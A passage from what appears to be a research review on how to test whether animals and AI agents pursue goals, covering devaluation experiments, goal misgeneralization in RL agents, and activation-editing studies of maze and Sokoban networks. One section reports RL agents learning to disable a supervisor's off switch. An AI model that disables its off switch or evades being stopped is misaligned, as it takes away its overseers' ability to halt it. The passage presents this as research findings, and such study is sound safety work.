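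Covering the knot can also mislead. A volunteer who had worked out how the bands stretch could estimate where the hidden knot was and keep it roughly in place, so success with the knot covered is consistent with either mirroring or a goal plus a good memory. Failure with the knot covered isn't conclusive either, because a thermostat passes every step of the test. It holds the temperature steady when someone opens a window or lights a fire, and stops doing so when someone wraps its sensor in a blanket. Powers's test identifies which outcome a system keeps stable far better than a single disturbance could, but it doesn't show whether the system would stop pursuing that outcome if it lost its value.

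### Outcome devaluation

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may know that pressing produces food, and press because it wants some. It may also press because past rewards have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so that the lever now triggers pressing by itself. Psychologists call this link a *stimulus–response habit*, and it is a reactive rule. The two explanations make the same prediction as long as the rat wants the food. *Outcome devaluation* separates them in three steps:

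1. Train the rat to press the lever for a food.
2. Make the food unattractive while the rat has no chance to press. The experimenter can inject lithium chloride after the rat has eaten the food, which makes it ill, or let it eat the food until it has had enough.
3. Give the rat the lever again, with no food for pressing, and count the presses.

The third step has to test the rat without food. If pressing still produced the food, even a purely habitual rat would slow down, because it would taste something nasty after each press. Without food, the rat learns nothing new about what pressing brings, so it can press less for the devalued food only by combining two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing produced this food and that this food is now bad. A reactive rule cannot combine them, because nothing in it represents the food.

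Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, needed to rule out the possibility that illness just makes rats sluggish. They let hungry rats earn one type of food by pressing a lever and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then used illness to make one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. The groups therefore differed only in whether the rats had pressed the lever for the food they now disliked. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less in the test than the control group. When Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again, they confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

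According to Nelson, these rats had earned only 100 rewards, 50 at one per press and 50 at an average of one for every nine presses. An earlier experiment by Adams, with five days of training, had found no effect of devaluation. In 1982 Adams therefore compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, all at one per press. Devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewards but not after 500. When pressing produced the food again, both devalued groups pressed less, so the heavily trained rats did dislike the food, but their dislike didn't reduce their pressing until they tasted it again.

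Repetition alone doesn't explain the change. Adams trained other rats to make about 500 presses for only 100 rewards, and they remained sensitive to devaluation when this took two days but not when it took ten. Rats that received many extra rewards with the lever out of reach also became insensitive, although they had pressed no more than usual. The schedule of rewards also matters. A rat that presses faster earns more food if the food depends on the number of presses, but little more if food becomes available only after some time has passed. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats trained on the second schedule became insensitive after much less training. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on several actions and rewards at once and found that they remained sensitive even after long training.

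### What a failed devaluation test leaves open

When a rat ignores devaluation, this shows that a goal isn't controlling that action at present, but the rat may still have one. Nelson describes an experiment in which Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross (2003) trained rats until pressing was habitual and then silenced the infralimbic cortex, a small region near the front of the brain. The rats immediately became sensitive to the value of the food again. As with the rats in the cross-shaped maze, the knowledge had survived, and the habit had been stopping it from affecting what they did.

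A rat may also fail because it has not yet found out that it dislikes the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards and the others six hours later, too late to connect the illness it caused with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often.

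An experimenter who had recorded only the first action would have called it a habit. But in a second experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again before the test reduced the first action too. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions far from the reward depend on a value the animal has to learn by tasting, whereas actions close to it change more directly. The same animal can therefore appear goal-directed or habitual at the same moment, depending on which action the experimenter records.

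### Contingency degradation

Devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth. *Contingency degradation* leaves its worth alone and changes whether the action produces it. One way to express the link is

ΔP = P(food after a press) − P(food without a press)

Suppose a press has a 5% chance of producing food, and food never comes without one. ΔP is then 0.05. The experimenter then adds free food, so that each second without a press also has a 5% chance of food. ΔP drops to zero, and a rat that knows what its pressing achieves should stop, because pressing no longer makes food more likely. But a habit that depends only on reward after the movement should not weaken, because food still follows a press exactly as often as before.

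Free food may also make an animal less hungry or keep it busy eating. *Controlling one's world* addresses this with an experiment on marmosets that had learned to earn two kinds of juice with two different actions. In some sessions the free juice was the kind the animal was working for, which made the action pointless. In others it was the other kind, so the action was still useful. The marmosets responded less when the juices matched.

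In a harsher version, the *omission schedule*, the action prevents the reward. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats on two levers that both produced food pellets, then started to deliver sugar solution as well. Pressing one of the levers delayed the sugar. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever began to press that lever less. Rats that had earned 360 on each did not respond differently to the two levers, which fits the results from devaluation.

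### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson combined the two kinds of test into a standard for saying that an animal acts from a belief and a desire. The standard requires that the animal's action depend both on whether the action causes the outcome, which is evidence of a belief, and on the outcome's current value, which is evidence of a desire.

*Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* shows why one test is not enough. Rats given a drug that disrupts memory still responded to a change in the value of food, but they were less sensitive to contingency, meaning whether their action affected the delivery of food. The same study found that poking the nose into the place where food arrives also depends on the food's value. Animals tend to approach a signal for food whether or not approaching helps, so this tendency can make their behavior sensitive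 to value even if they don't know that an action works.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief by itself. A rat may fail a test because it lacks the belief, or because the experimenter was wrong about what the rat wanted. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, agree and give an example. Thirst changed how rats worked for sugar solution only if they had already had both sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would have expected thirst to make the rats keener on the solution, and would have wrongly concluded that they had no desire for it. Heyes and Dickinson argue that researchers should be cautious about negative results, but not so cautious that no result could count against a belief, since people readily see purpose even in a sunflower that turns toward the sun.

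A second objection concerns chicks that had to walk away from a food bowl to get food but kept walking toward it. They still got food on about 30% of trials, and Allen and Bekoff suggested that this might be enough to sustain a mistaken belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a pigeon that lost its food whenever it pecked at a light. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the light signalled food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A mistaken belief that pecking works is a poor explanation, because the pigeon resumed pecking after getting food when it did not peck.

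Allen and Bekoff also argued that a mental state can affect behaviour without leading to an action that meets the criteria. A bee might have a map of its surroundings, for example. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell from behaviour that the map represents something for the bee unless the bee acts sensibly in light of it. This is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't show that such states are absent. Meeting the criteria is therefore strong evidence that an animal has a goal, but an animal that fails them may still have one. Policy G, for example, was written to pursue a goal but fails the first criterion, because it chooses the same moves after someone swaps its controls.

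### Failures to produce habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training turns goal-directed actions into habits in people, as it appears to in rats. People pressed keys for two snacks during one day or three days of training, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The 16 people with one day of training cut back on pressing for that snack, while the 15 with three days kept pressing for it.

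de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce the effect. In two of the experiments, people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks or loud noises, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the sources. In another, people earned coins, some of which later lost their value. The last two copied Tricomi's experiment closely. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times better the results fit the hypothesis that training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation than the hypothesis that it does.

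| Outcome | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | 1.8 |
| Avoiding noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | 0.7 |
| Coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | 4.0 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

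None of the experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The bottom three provide moderate evidence against an effect, and the top two provide hardly any evidence either way. People did adjust to the devaluation itself. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses to the disconnected shock by 74 percentage points and to the live shock by 2.

de Wit and colleagues warn that even their longest training may have been too short, and mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a habit. Their participants could also give the task their full attention, whereas Tricomi's were lying in a noisy brain scanner. Later studies have mostly agreed with them. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used contingency instead of value. In three experiments, people who had trained for three days cut back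 as much as those with less training when pressing began to make a reward less likely. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022), repetition made people feel that they were responding more automatically, but it didn't make them respond more habitually.

Two larger replications of Tricomi's experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of longer training. However, most people in both training groups kept pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so readily that a single day of training is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, so they might have been saving them for later,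 trying to do well in the experiment, or pressing because they were bored.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then told participants that one of the two would reduce their earnings. Among 107 students, training for three days instead of one again made no difference. Far fewer people ignored the devaluation than before, and those who did tended not to rate the devalued item as unpleasant. The team reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found the same pattern, with people seeming more habitual when the snack had lost less of its appeal.

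The devaluation test is vulnerable to this mistake because it identifies a habit by the absence of a change. A person acting from habit should keep pressing at the same rate, but so might someone who still values the food, has another reason to press, or has forgotten which key produced what. An experiment that is too small could also miss a real change. A drop in pressing has far fewer explanations, so the test is better at showing that a goal is present than that one is absent. To infer a habit, an experimenter at least has to check how much each person likes the outcome and whether they know what the action does.

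A stronger method is to look for a response that only a habit would produce. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed some of the pairings. People pressed the new key when they had enough time to prepare. When they had to respond almost at once, they often pressed the old key, even though they knew it was wrong and would rarely have chosen it by guessing.

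## Experiments that change the task or surroundings of a trained agent

Outcome devaluation requires an animal that can learn, between training and test, that its food has gone bad. A network usually can't do this once its training has ended, so experimenters keep the reward's value fixed and change where the reward is, what surrounds it, or what happens to the agent's actions. Unlike psychologists, they control everything their subject has experienced, so they can make two cues coincide throughout training and separate them only in the test.

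### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a game that Ward and colleagues later used to illustrate their definition of intention. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels with monsters and other obstacles, always placing the coin at the far right. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place, the network still got past the obstacles but collected the coin only by accident.

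Koch and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it missed the coin and reached the end. When they put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent ran past the coin to the end about a third as often. It also died or got stuck more often, which may explain part of the drop, since an agent that dies halfway can't reach the end. Still, the small change in training clearly had a large effect.

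The share of coins collected can wrongly suggest that an agent is after the coin but isn't very good at getting it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59% of them. A policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.5%. The trained agent's 3.6-percentage-point advantage could easily come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava.

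Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own company's training method, which let the agent keep learning in the new levels without further reward from the game. With one bit of human feedback about which of two candidate objectives was correct, the agent's success rate rose to 72%. In one level, the original agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, leaving the coin behind, while the retrained agent turned back for it. Turning back is more informative than the overall score because a rule of moving right would not produce it.

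More varied training can also produce a stable outcome outside the training distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. The agent can't have learned a separate response to each coin position in the other 80%, because it never trained on those positions. A reactive rule of moving toward any coin in view would still explain this behavior.

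### Whether "go to the end" is a goal or a rule

Koch and colleagues call reaching the end of the level the agent's "behavioral objective". They use the term in Dennett's sense and don't assume that anything inside the network represents the end of the level. In a later version of their paper, they tested this description further.

The network has two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next move. The *critic* predicts how much reward is still to come, which guides training but does not affect the choice of moves during a run. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's prediction was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, which is also where the critic's prediction peaked. All 114 times the agent reached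 the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

So "reach the wall" is the wrong description. The agent may have had the goal of getting as far right as possible, or it may have followed a rule of moving right and jumping over obstacles. A level whose only route to the right-hand end began with a long detour to the left would help distinguish these, because an agent following the rule would get stuck.

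Their maze experiment is harder to explain with a simple rule. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. These mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the way to the corner often leads away from it at first, and policy R would get stuck in a dead end. The network also has no memory, so it has to find a sensible move from the current image alone.

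The network must therefore have learned something about routes. But the corner never changed during training, so the network didn't need an internal state that could represent different destinations. The corner could be a constant built into the whole calculation. Moving the cheese can't show whether the network has such a state, so researchers have since edited the activations of a maze network to find out.

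In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the top right corner of the screen, where the game displayed pictures of the keys it already had. This looks like a rule of approaching anything that resembles a key, but an agent with the goal of collecting keys could make the same mistake if it took the pictures for keys in the maze, much as policy G stops at the wrong square when its sensor gives a false reading.

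*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks more carefully than earlier work whether an agent that scores badly is pursuing the wrong target or is just incompetent, by also scoring it on the unintended target. In its version of the cheese maze, the mouse gets a point on this second score the first time it reaches the corner. In the game with keys, no test level has more than three chests within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent is collecting them for their own sake. The agents performed well on levels where the two targets coincided, and they could still pursue the unintended target where the two differed, so lack of skill was not the main reason for their low scores. However, R would pass the same check on an open grid, so the check can't distinguish a wrong goal from a competent rule.

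### Separating two cues that agree

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) had already described a general way to investigate an agent from outside. An analyst who knows nothing about the agent's training proposes explanations of its behaviour, then looks for interventions under which those explanations predict different behaviour.

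Their first case is a T-shaped maze with a pill at the end of the left or right arm, and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor went with the side the pill was on. Agent B trained on all four combinations. In mazes where floor and pill agree, both reach the pill about 99% of the time, so watching them is no help. The analyst then decides at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. The floor still matches the pill in half of the resulting mazes, so an agent that goes only by the floor should succeed with probability

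½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Agent A succeeded 54% of the time when the pill was on the left and 47% when it was on the right. Agent B succeeded 99.6% of the time on both sides. When the analyst changed the floor instead, A went to the side that matched the new floor about 99% of the time, while B's choice didn't depend on the floor.

The experiment shows what each agent's choice depends on, which rules out the pill as A's goal in these mazes. It is less clear whether the pill is B's goal, because B had seen all four combinations in training and a rule of turning toward a visible pill would give the same results.

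Déletang and colleagues also tested how an agent behaves outside its training distribution. One agent, trained with a reward placed anywhere in a square room, later collected it about 99% of the time wherever the analyst put it. Another, trained with the reward only in the southern part of the room, collected it 99% of the time there, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An agent that had the reward as its goal and could navigate an empty room should do equally well everywhere. The second agent's results look more like a learned response that generalizes partly beyond its training situations, and better to the west than to the east.

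### Memory inside the agent and memory left in the world

Hiding the green square after two moves on the grid was meant to distinguish an agent that keeps an internal state representing the goal from one that only reacts to what it sees. A third case from Déletang and colleagues shows a weakness in that test.

Two agents are each tested in a T-shaped maze, where they see only the squares immediately around them. A tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates which arm contains the reward, but the tile is out of sight long before the agent reaches the junction. One agent has an internal memory and the other does not, yet both go to the correct arm at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walks along the wall on the side where it will have to turn, so its position in the corridor records which way to go.

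Near the end of the corridor, the analyst pushes each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with internal memory still reaches the correct arm in 99.6% of runs. The other agent succeeds in 11% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other cue, because it follows the wrong wall to the wrong arm.

A policy without memory could pass the hidden-goal test on the grid in a similar way, by moving to the edge nearest the goal before the goal disappears and then following that edge. To rule this out, an experimenter should hide the goal and then push the agent.

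Even an agent that still succeeds after being pushed may not have a goal. It might remember that it saw grass, that it should turn left, or that the reward is in the left arm. Only a memory of where the reward is would represent an outcome. A test based on Tolman's cross-shaped maze could distinguish a stored turn from a stored place. After the agent has seen the cue, the experimenter would place it on the far side of the junction, facing back toward the junction. An agent that had stored a turn would then enter the wrong arm.

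### Overriding an agent's actions

G recovered easily when its move was replaced with another one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when such overrides are a regular part of training. In one of its grid worlds, a supervisor may prevent the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the destination. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, with a bias away from the destination.

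They trained agents with four algorithms, which all faced the same rewards.

| Training algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The explanation lies in how each algorithm estimates the value of a move. Q-learning moves its estimate toward

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

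where γ is the discount for delay. Empirical Sarsa moves its estimate toward

reward + γ × (value of the next action that was carried out)

Suppose that reaching the destination gives a reward of 10, that the supervisor stops the agent for good half the time, and that disabling the off switch first reduces the reward by 1. Without discounting, Q-learning gives the direct route a value of 10, because the value is calculated as if the agent will always carry out its best next action. Disabling the switch first has a value of only 9, so the agent goes straight to the destination. Empirical Sarsa includes the times when the supervisor stopped the agent, so it gives the direct route a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the agent disables the switch.

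Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy selects next, even if that action is overridden, and ends up behaving like Q-learning. Evolution strategies use only the total reward each version of the policy earns, so they take the overrides into account.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent's actions, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent trained this way takes the same route with or without a supervisor, because the formula that trained it assumes that its actions won't be overridden. Someone who saw only its behaviour might instead conclude that it was following a fixed sequence, or that it didn't mind being stopped.

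Disabling the off switch also doesn't show that an agent has an internal goal, though it can look like a sign of one because an agent that is switched off can't achieve anything. The agent trained with empirical Sarsa learned to remove this obstacle to reaching the destination, but it is only a table with one number for each action in each state. No single part of the table represents the destination, so an experimenter can't change one part to redirect the agent in every state. By the working definition, the agent therefore has no internal goal.

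The results also depend on what the experimenter records. If the training data contained the move the drunk agent chose, instead of the move it ended up making, Q-learning would treat drunkenness as a feature of the world and learn to avoid the whisky. This complicates the later proposal by Kenton and colleagues that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Q-learning adapts if someone moves the destination, but whether it adapts to an override depends on which move the experimenter records.

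### A language model and a useless key

Some behaviour that is useful in training continues when it no longer serves any purpose. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents that had to fetch a reward from behind a door, which could be locked or open. When the analyst left the door open, the agent trained with both open and locked doors picked up the key in 51% of runs, while the agent trained only with locked doors picked it up in 99.6%. Both agents almost always got the reward, so this difference doesn't show up in their success rates.

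GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids, showed a weaker tendency of this sort, picking up a useless key in 17% of runs. Its non-optimal moves went toward the key 75% of the time, but this should be compared with roughly 50%, because about half of all possible moves on an open grid bring an agent closer to any given square. The 75% is also based on few moves, at most 84, since the model had an accuracy of 97.2% over 100 runs of at most 30 moves each.

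Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often it took the same route without the key. Its success rate was 71% with the key and 76% on matching grids without it, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 100 pairs of runs.

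Still, the key probably did attract the model. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully suppress this association. Alternatively, the prompt may have caused the attraction by explaining what the letter K on the grid meant, since a reader might reasonably take the explanation as a sign that the key was worth collecting. Repeating the runs with the key renamed as a pebble would help distinguish these explanations.

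The same model performed stably on rotated, reflected and transposed grids, which is evidence against habits tied to a direction or a place, such as R's. But a rule of stepping toward the goal would also work equally well on rotated grids. Such a rule does perfectly on open grids and badly in mazes. The model showed the same pattern, with all of its moves optimal on open grids and 67% optimal in the most maze-like ones. A planner of limited ability would show this pattern too, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether the model plans or follows the rule.

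Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network identified the contents of about three quarters of the squares on 11 by 11 grids, while a simpler linear probe identified 39%. On average, the goal's reconstructed position was less than two squares from its true position, even on the largest grids. After the model reasoned about its move, the activations contained less information about the grid and more about the next action.

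They then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that some mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate picture by chance. Across all moves, 87% were optimal on the real grid and 83% on the reconstructed one, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly better. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal made the reconstruction the better predictor, but it also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

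To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers also copied activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was on a different square. This changed the model's choice of action only when they copied all the layers at once, either at the positions that held the grid or just before the answer. Copying every layer at the grid's positions is close to giving the model a different grid, so the effect there is only weak evidence that the model uses the particular map the probes found.

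The prompt also told the model what its goal was and showed the goal's position, so a representation of that position could be a copy of part of the input. If the model uses that copy to select actions, it may count as an internal goal during the run, but the experiment doesn't show what the model would pursue without an instruction. The key is an exception because nobody told the model to pursue it, but the evidence about the key is also the weakest.

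### Reversing the goal that a policy receives

When the goal is an input, an experimenter can change it and leave everything else alone. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built policies that make this easy. An encoder, written ψ, turns positions into points in a learned space. It learns from the routes the agent has taken, so that distances in the space reflect how hard it is to get from one place to another. The policy receives the agent's physical state along with two facts about the target:

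distance = length of ψ(target) − ψ(current position)

direction = (ψ(target) − ψ(current position)) / distance

Three trained policies steered a simulated robot through a U-shaped maze, using 42 pairs of start and goal and four initial headings. With the correct goal direction, the robot reached the goal in 45.8% of runs. With the direction reversed and everything else the same, it reached the goal in 0.2%, or about one run in 504. Substituting the direction of a different goal, a perpendicular direction or zero also reduced success substantially.

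This is good evidence that the policy uses its goal input, which a probe could not establish. The drop in success is weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing a different target after the change. A reversed direction in the learned space may not correspond to any place in the maze, and a robot that receives a meaningless input will also miss the goal. The evidence would be much stronger if the robot competently reached the other goal after the experimenter supplied that goal's direction.

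In a task where a robot pushes a puck, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still touched the puck frequently, so the change had not simply disabled it, which eases this worry a little.

Swaminathan and colleagues also tested whether the policy's action stays the same when a change of target shouldn't affect it. They replaced the final goal with a point halfway along the shortest route, using 20,000 pairs of start and goal for each of three policies in a simpler maze. An agent should set off in the same direction for either target. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the average agreement between the two actions was 0.79. When the new target was as far from the start as the halfway point but off the route, the average was −0.07. The policy therefore responds to what the target implies about the next move, and its action mostly stays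 the same when a new target doesn't change that move.

All of this would also be true of a driver who follows a satellite navigation system's arrows without knowing the destination. Reversing the arrows would make the driver miss the destination, and replacing the destination with a town on the way would change nothing at first. The encoder, like the navigation system, does some of the route-finding. Where the straight line to the goal conflicted with the shortest route, moving to shorten the learned distance gave a correct first step in 71% of cases. The policy might therefore only be turning an arrow into movements, which a reactive rule can do. The target meets much of the working definition of an internal goal if the system under test includes the encoder and the target someone gave it, but the goal is outside the system if we test only the policy, which receives a new arrow at every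 step.

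## Experiments that change activations inside the network

An activation edit can distinguish policy G from a lookup table that makes the same moves, which no test from outside the network can do. G stores the goal's position as a separate item, which the table lacks. If an experimenter changes the stored position from (5,5) to (1,5) while G is running, G will go to (1,5) from any square and around any wall, although the goal hasn't moved.

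The working definition of an internal goal calls for experiments that change activations inside the network. Nobody knows beforehand where a trained network might represent a goal, so researchers usually look for a candidate with a probe or by eye, edit it, and compare the result with a matched run without the edit. They often also try a random edit of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

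Redirecting the agent isn't enough to show that it has an internal goal, because changing the record of where the green square is would also redirect the policy that steps toward green. The agent should also get around obstacles on the way to its new destination.

### The maze network and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind on one of the maze networks that Koch and colleagues had trained. In the network's training mazes, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

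Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time. The distances were the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. The network seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, whereas a good planner would ignore that distance because only the number of steps affects how long the trip takes.

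A layer about halfway through the network has 128 CNN channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these by eye and found eleven with high values where the cheese was. To check whether the network uses these eleven channels, they replaced the channels' values with those from a run in another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was not. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position and, to a lesser extent, something else.

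Next, the researchers tried to direct the network to a chosen square of the maze. They set a single activation in one of the eleven CNN channels to +5.5, at the grid point that matched the square. The layer has 32,768 activations, yet after this one change the network often went to the chosen region instead of to the cheese.

To measure how far this control reached, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. Each square's score was

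(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where the p's are the probabilities of the n moves that lead straight there. In 13 by 13 mazes the score averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven CNN channels. These numbers sound better than they are. On a ten-move path, a score of 0.7 means a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of walking the path without a single deviation. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers hadn't found.

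Control was weaker for squares far from the path between the start, at the bottom left, and the top right corner. The edit made the network more likely to reach squares at every distance, but the network's usual tendency to head for the corner worked against it. The network also often heads for the corner instead of real cheese when the cheese is far from the corner. The edit reproduces the network's normal response to cheese, including its failures, which suggests that it works through the same mechanism as real cheese.

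It also suggests that the eleven CNN channels represent where the cheese is, not where the network is going. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network ignored the location those activations marked. In another edit that supports this reading, the researchers computed the difference between the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese. In most mazes, subtracting this difference made the network behave as if the cheese were hidden. Adding it didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese, though one might expect that if the difference represented the strength of a desire.

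The cheese record still meets much of the working definition. It stands for a place the network may reach, it combines with information about the walls, and changing it redirects the network in many mazes. But the definition refers to "a state", and the network has at least eleven overlapping copies of this record. The network is also attracted to the corner. The researchers could strengthen that attraction with a separate edit but could not weaken it by reversing the edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. If so, saying that it "has the goal of reaching the cheese" predicts little about its behavior in a new maze unless one also knows the distances.

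### Several targets in the same CNN channels

A maze with only one object can't show how a network chooses between objects, so researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. They put the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze and had it make the same moves four times, changing only the object at the end. The same CNN channels responded to all four objects, at a different level for each, whereas a network that worked like the one in the cheese maze might have had separate channels for each object. The channels' activity rose and fell almost identically across the four runs, with an average correlation of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another.

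If the activation level determines the target, shifting that level should change the target. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the agent normally took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in a late layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate, so shifting the level appears to select its goal.

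However, the dial may be setting something else. During a normal game, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects each object. In one CNN channel the average went from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. Raising every activation therefore puts the network in a state like the one it is in later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. If somebody ticks the first item on a shopper's list, the shopper will go straight to the second, without having changed their mind about what to buy. (This doesn't explain why lowering the activations sends the agent to the red key.)

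The researchers also set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time. After they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever objects were in them. This also suggests that these activations mark places to visit rather than kinds of object to collect.

The Heist results also show that the best layer for reading a target can be a bad one for changing it. A probe identified the current target with 98% accuracy from the late layer but only 20% from the first layer. Yet shifting the late layer sent the agent to the gem first in at most 3% of runs, while shifting the first layer did so in 50%. All of these results come from one small network in one game.

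### Plans for moving boxes

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target square. The agent can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

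They trained probes to read two things from the activations at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Similar probes given the board itself instead of the activations did far worse, so the network must have computed something about its future moves. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

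To find out whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. If g is the set of activations at a square and w is the direction that a probe associates with an answer such as "right" or "never", the edit is

g′ = g + w

The experiment used levels with a short route and a long route. In some levels the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in others it had to push a box to a target. The edit marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the agent or box toward the start of the long route. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The figures are averages over five separately trained probes or five random ones.

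| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random edits | Box goes the long way | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
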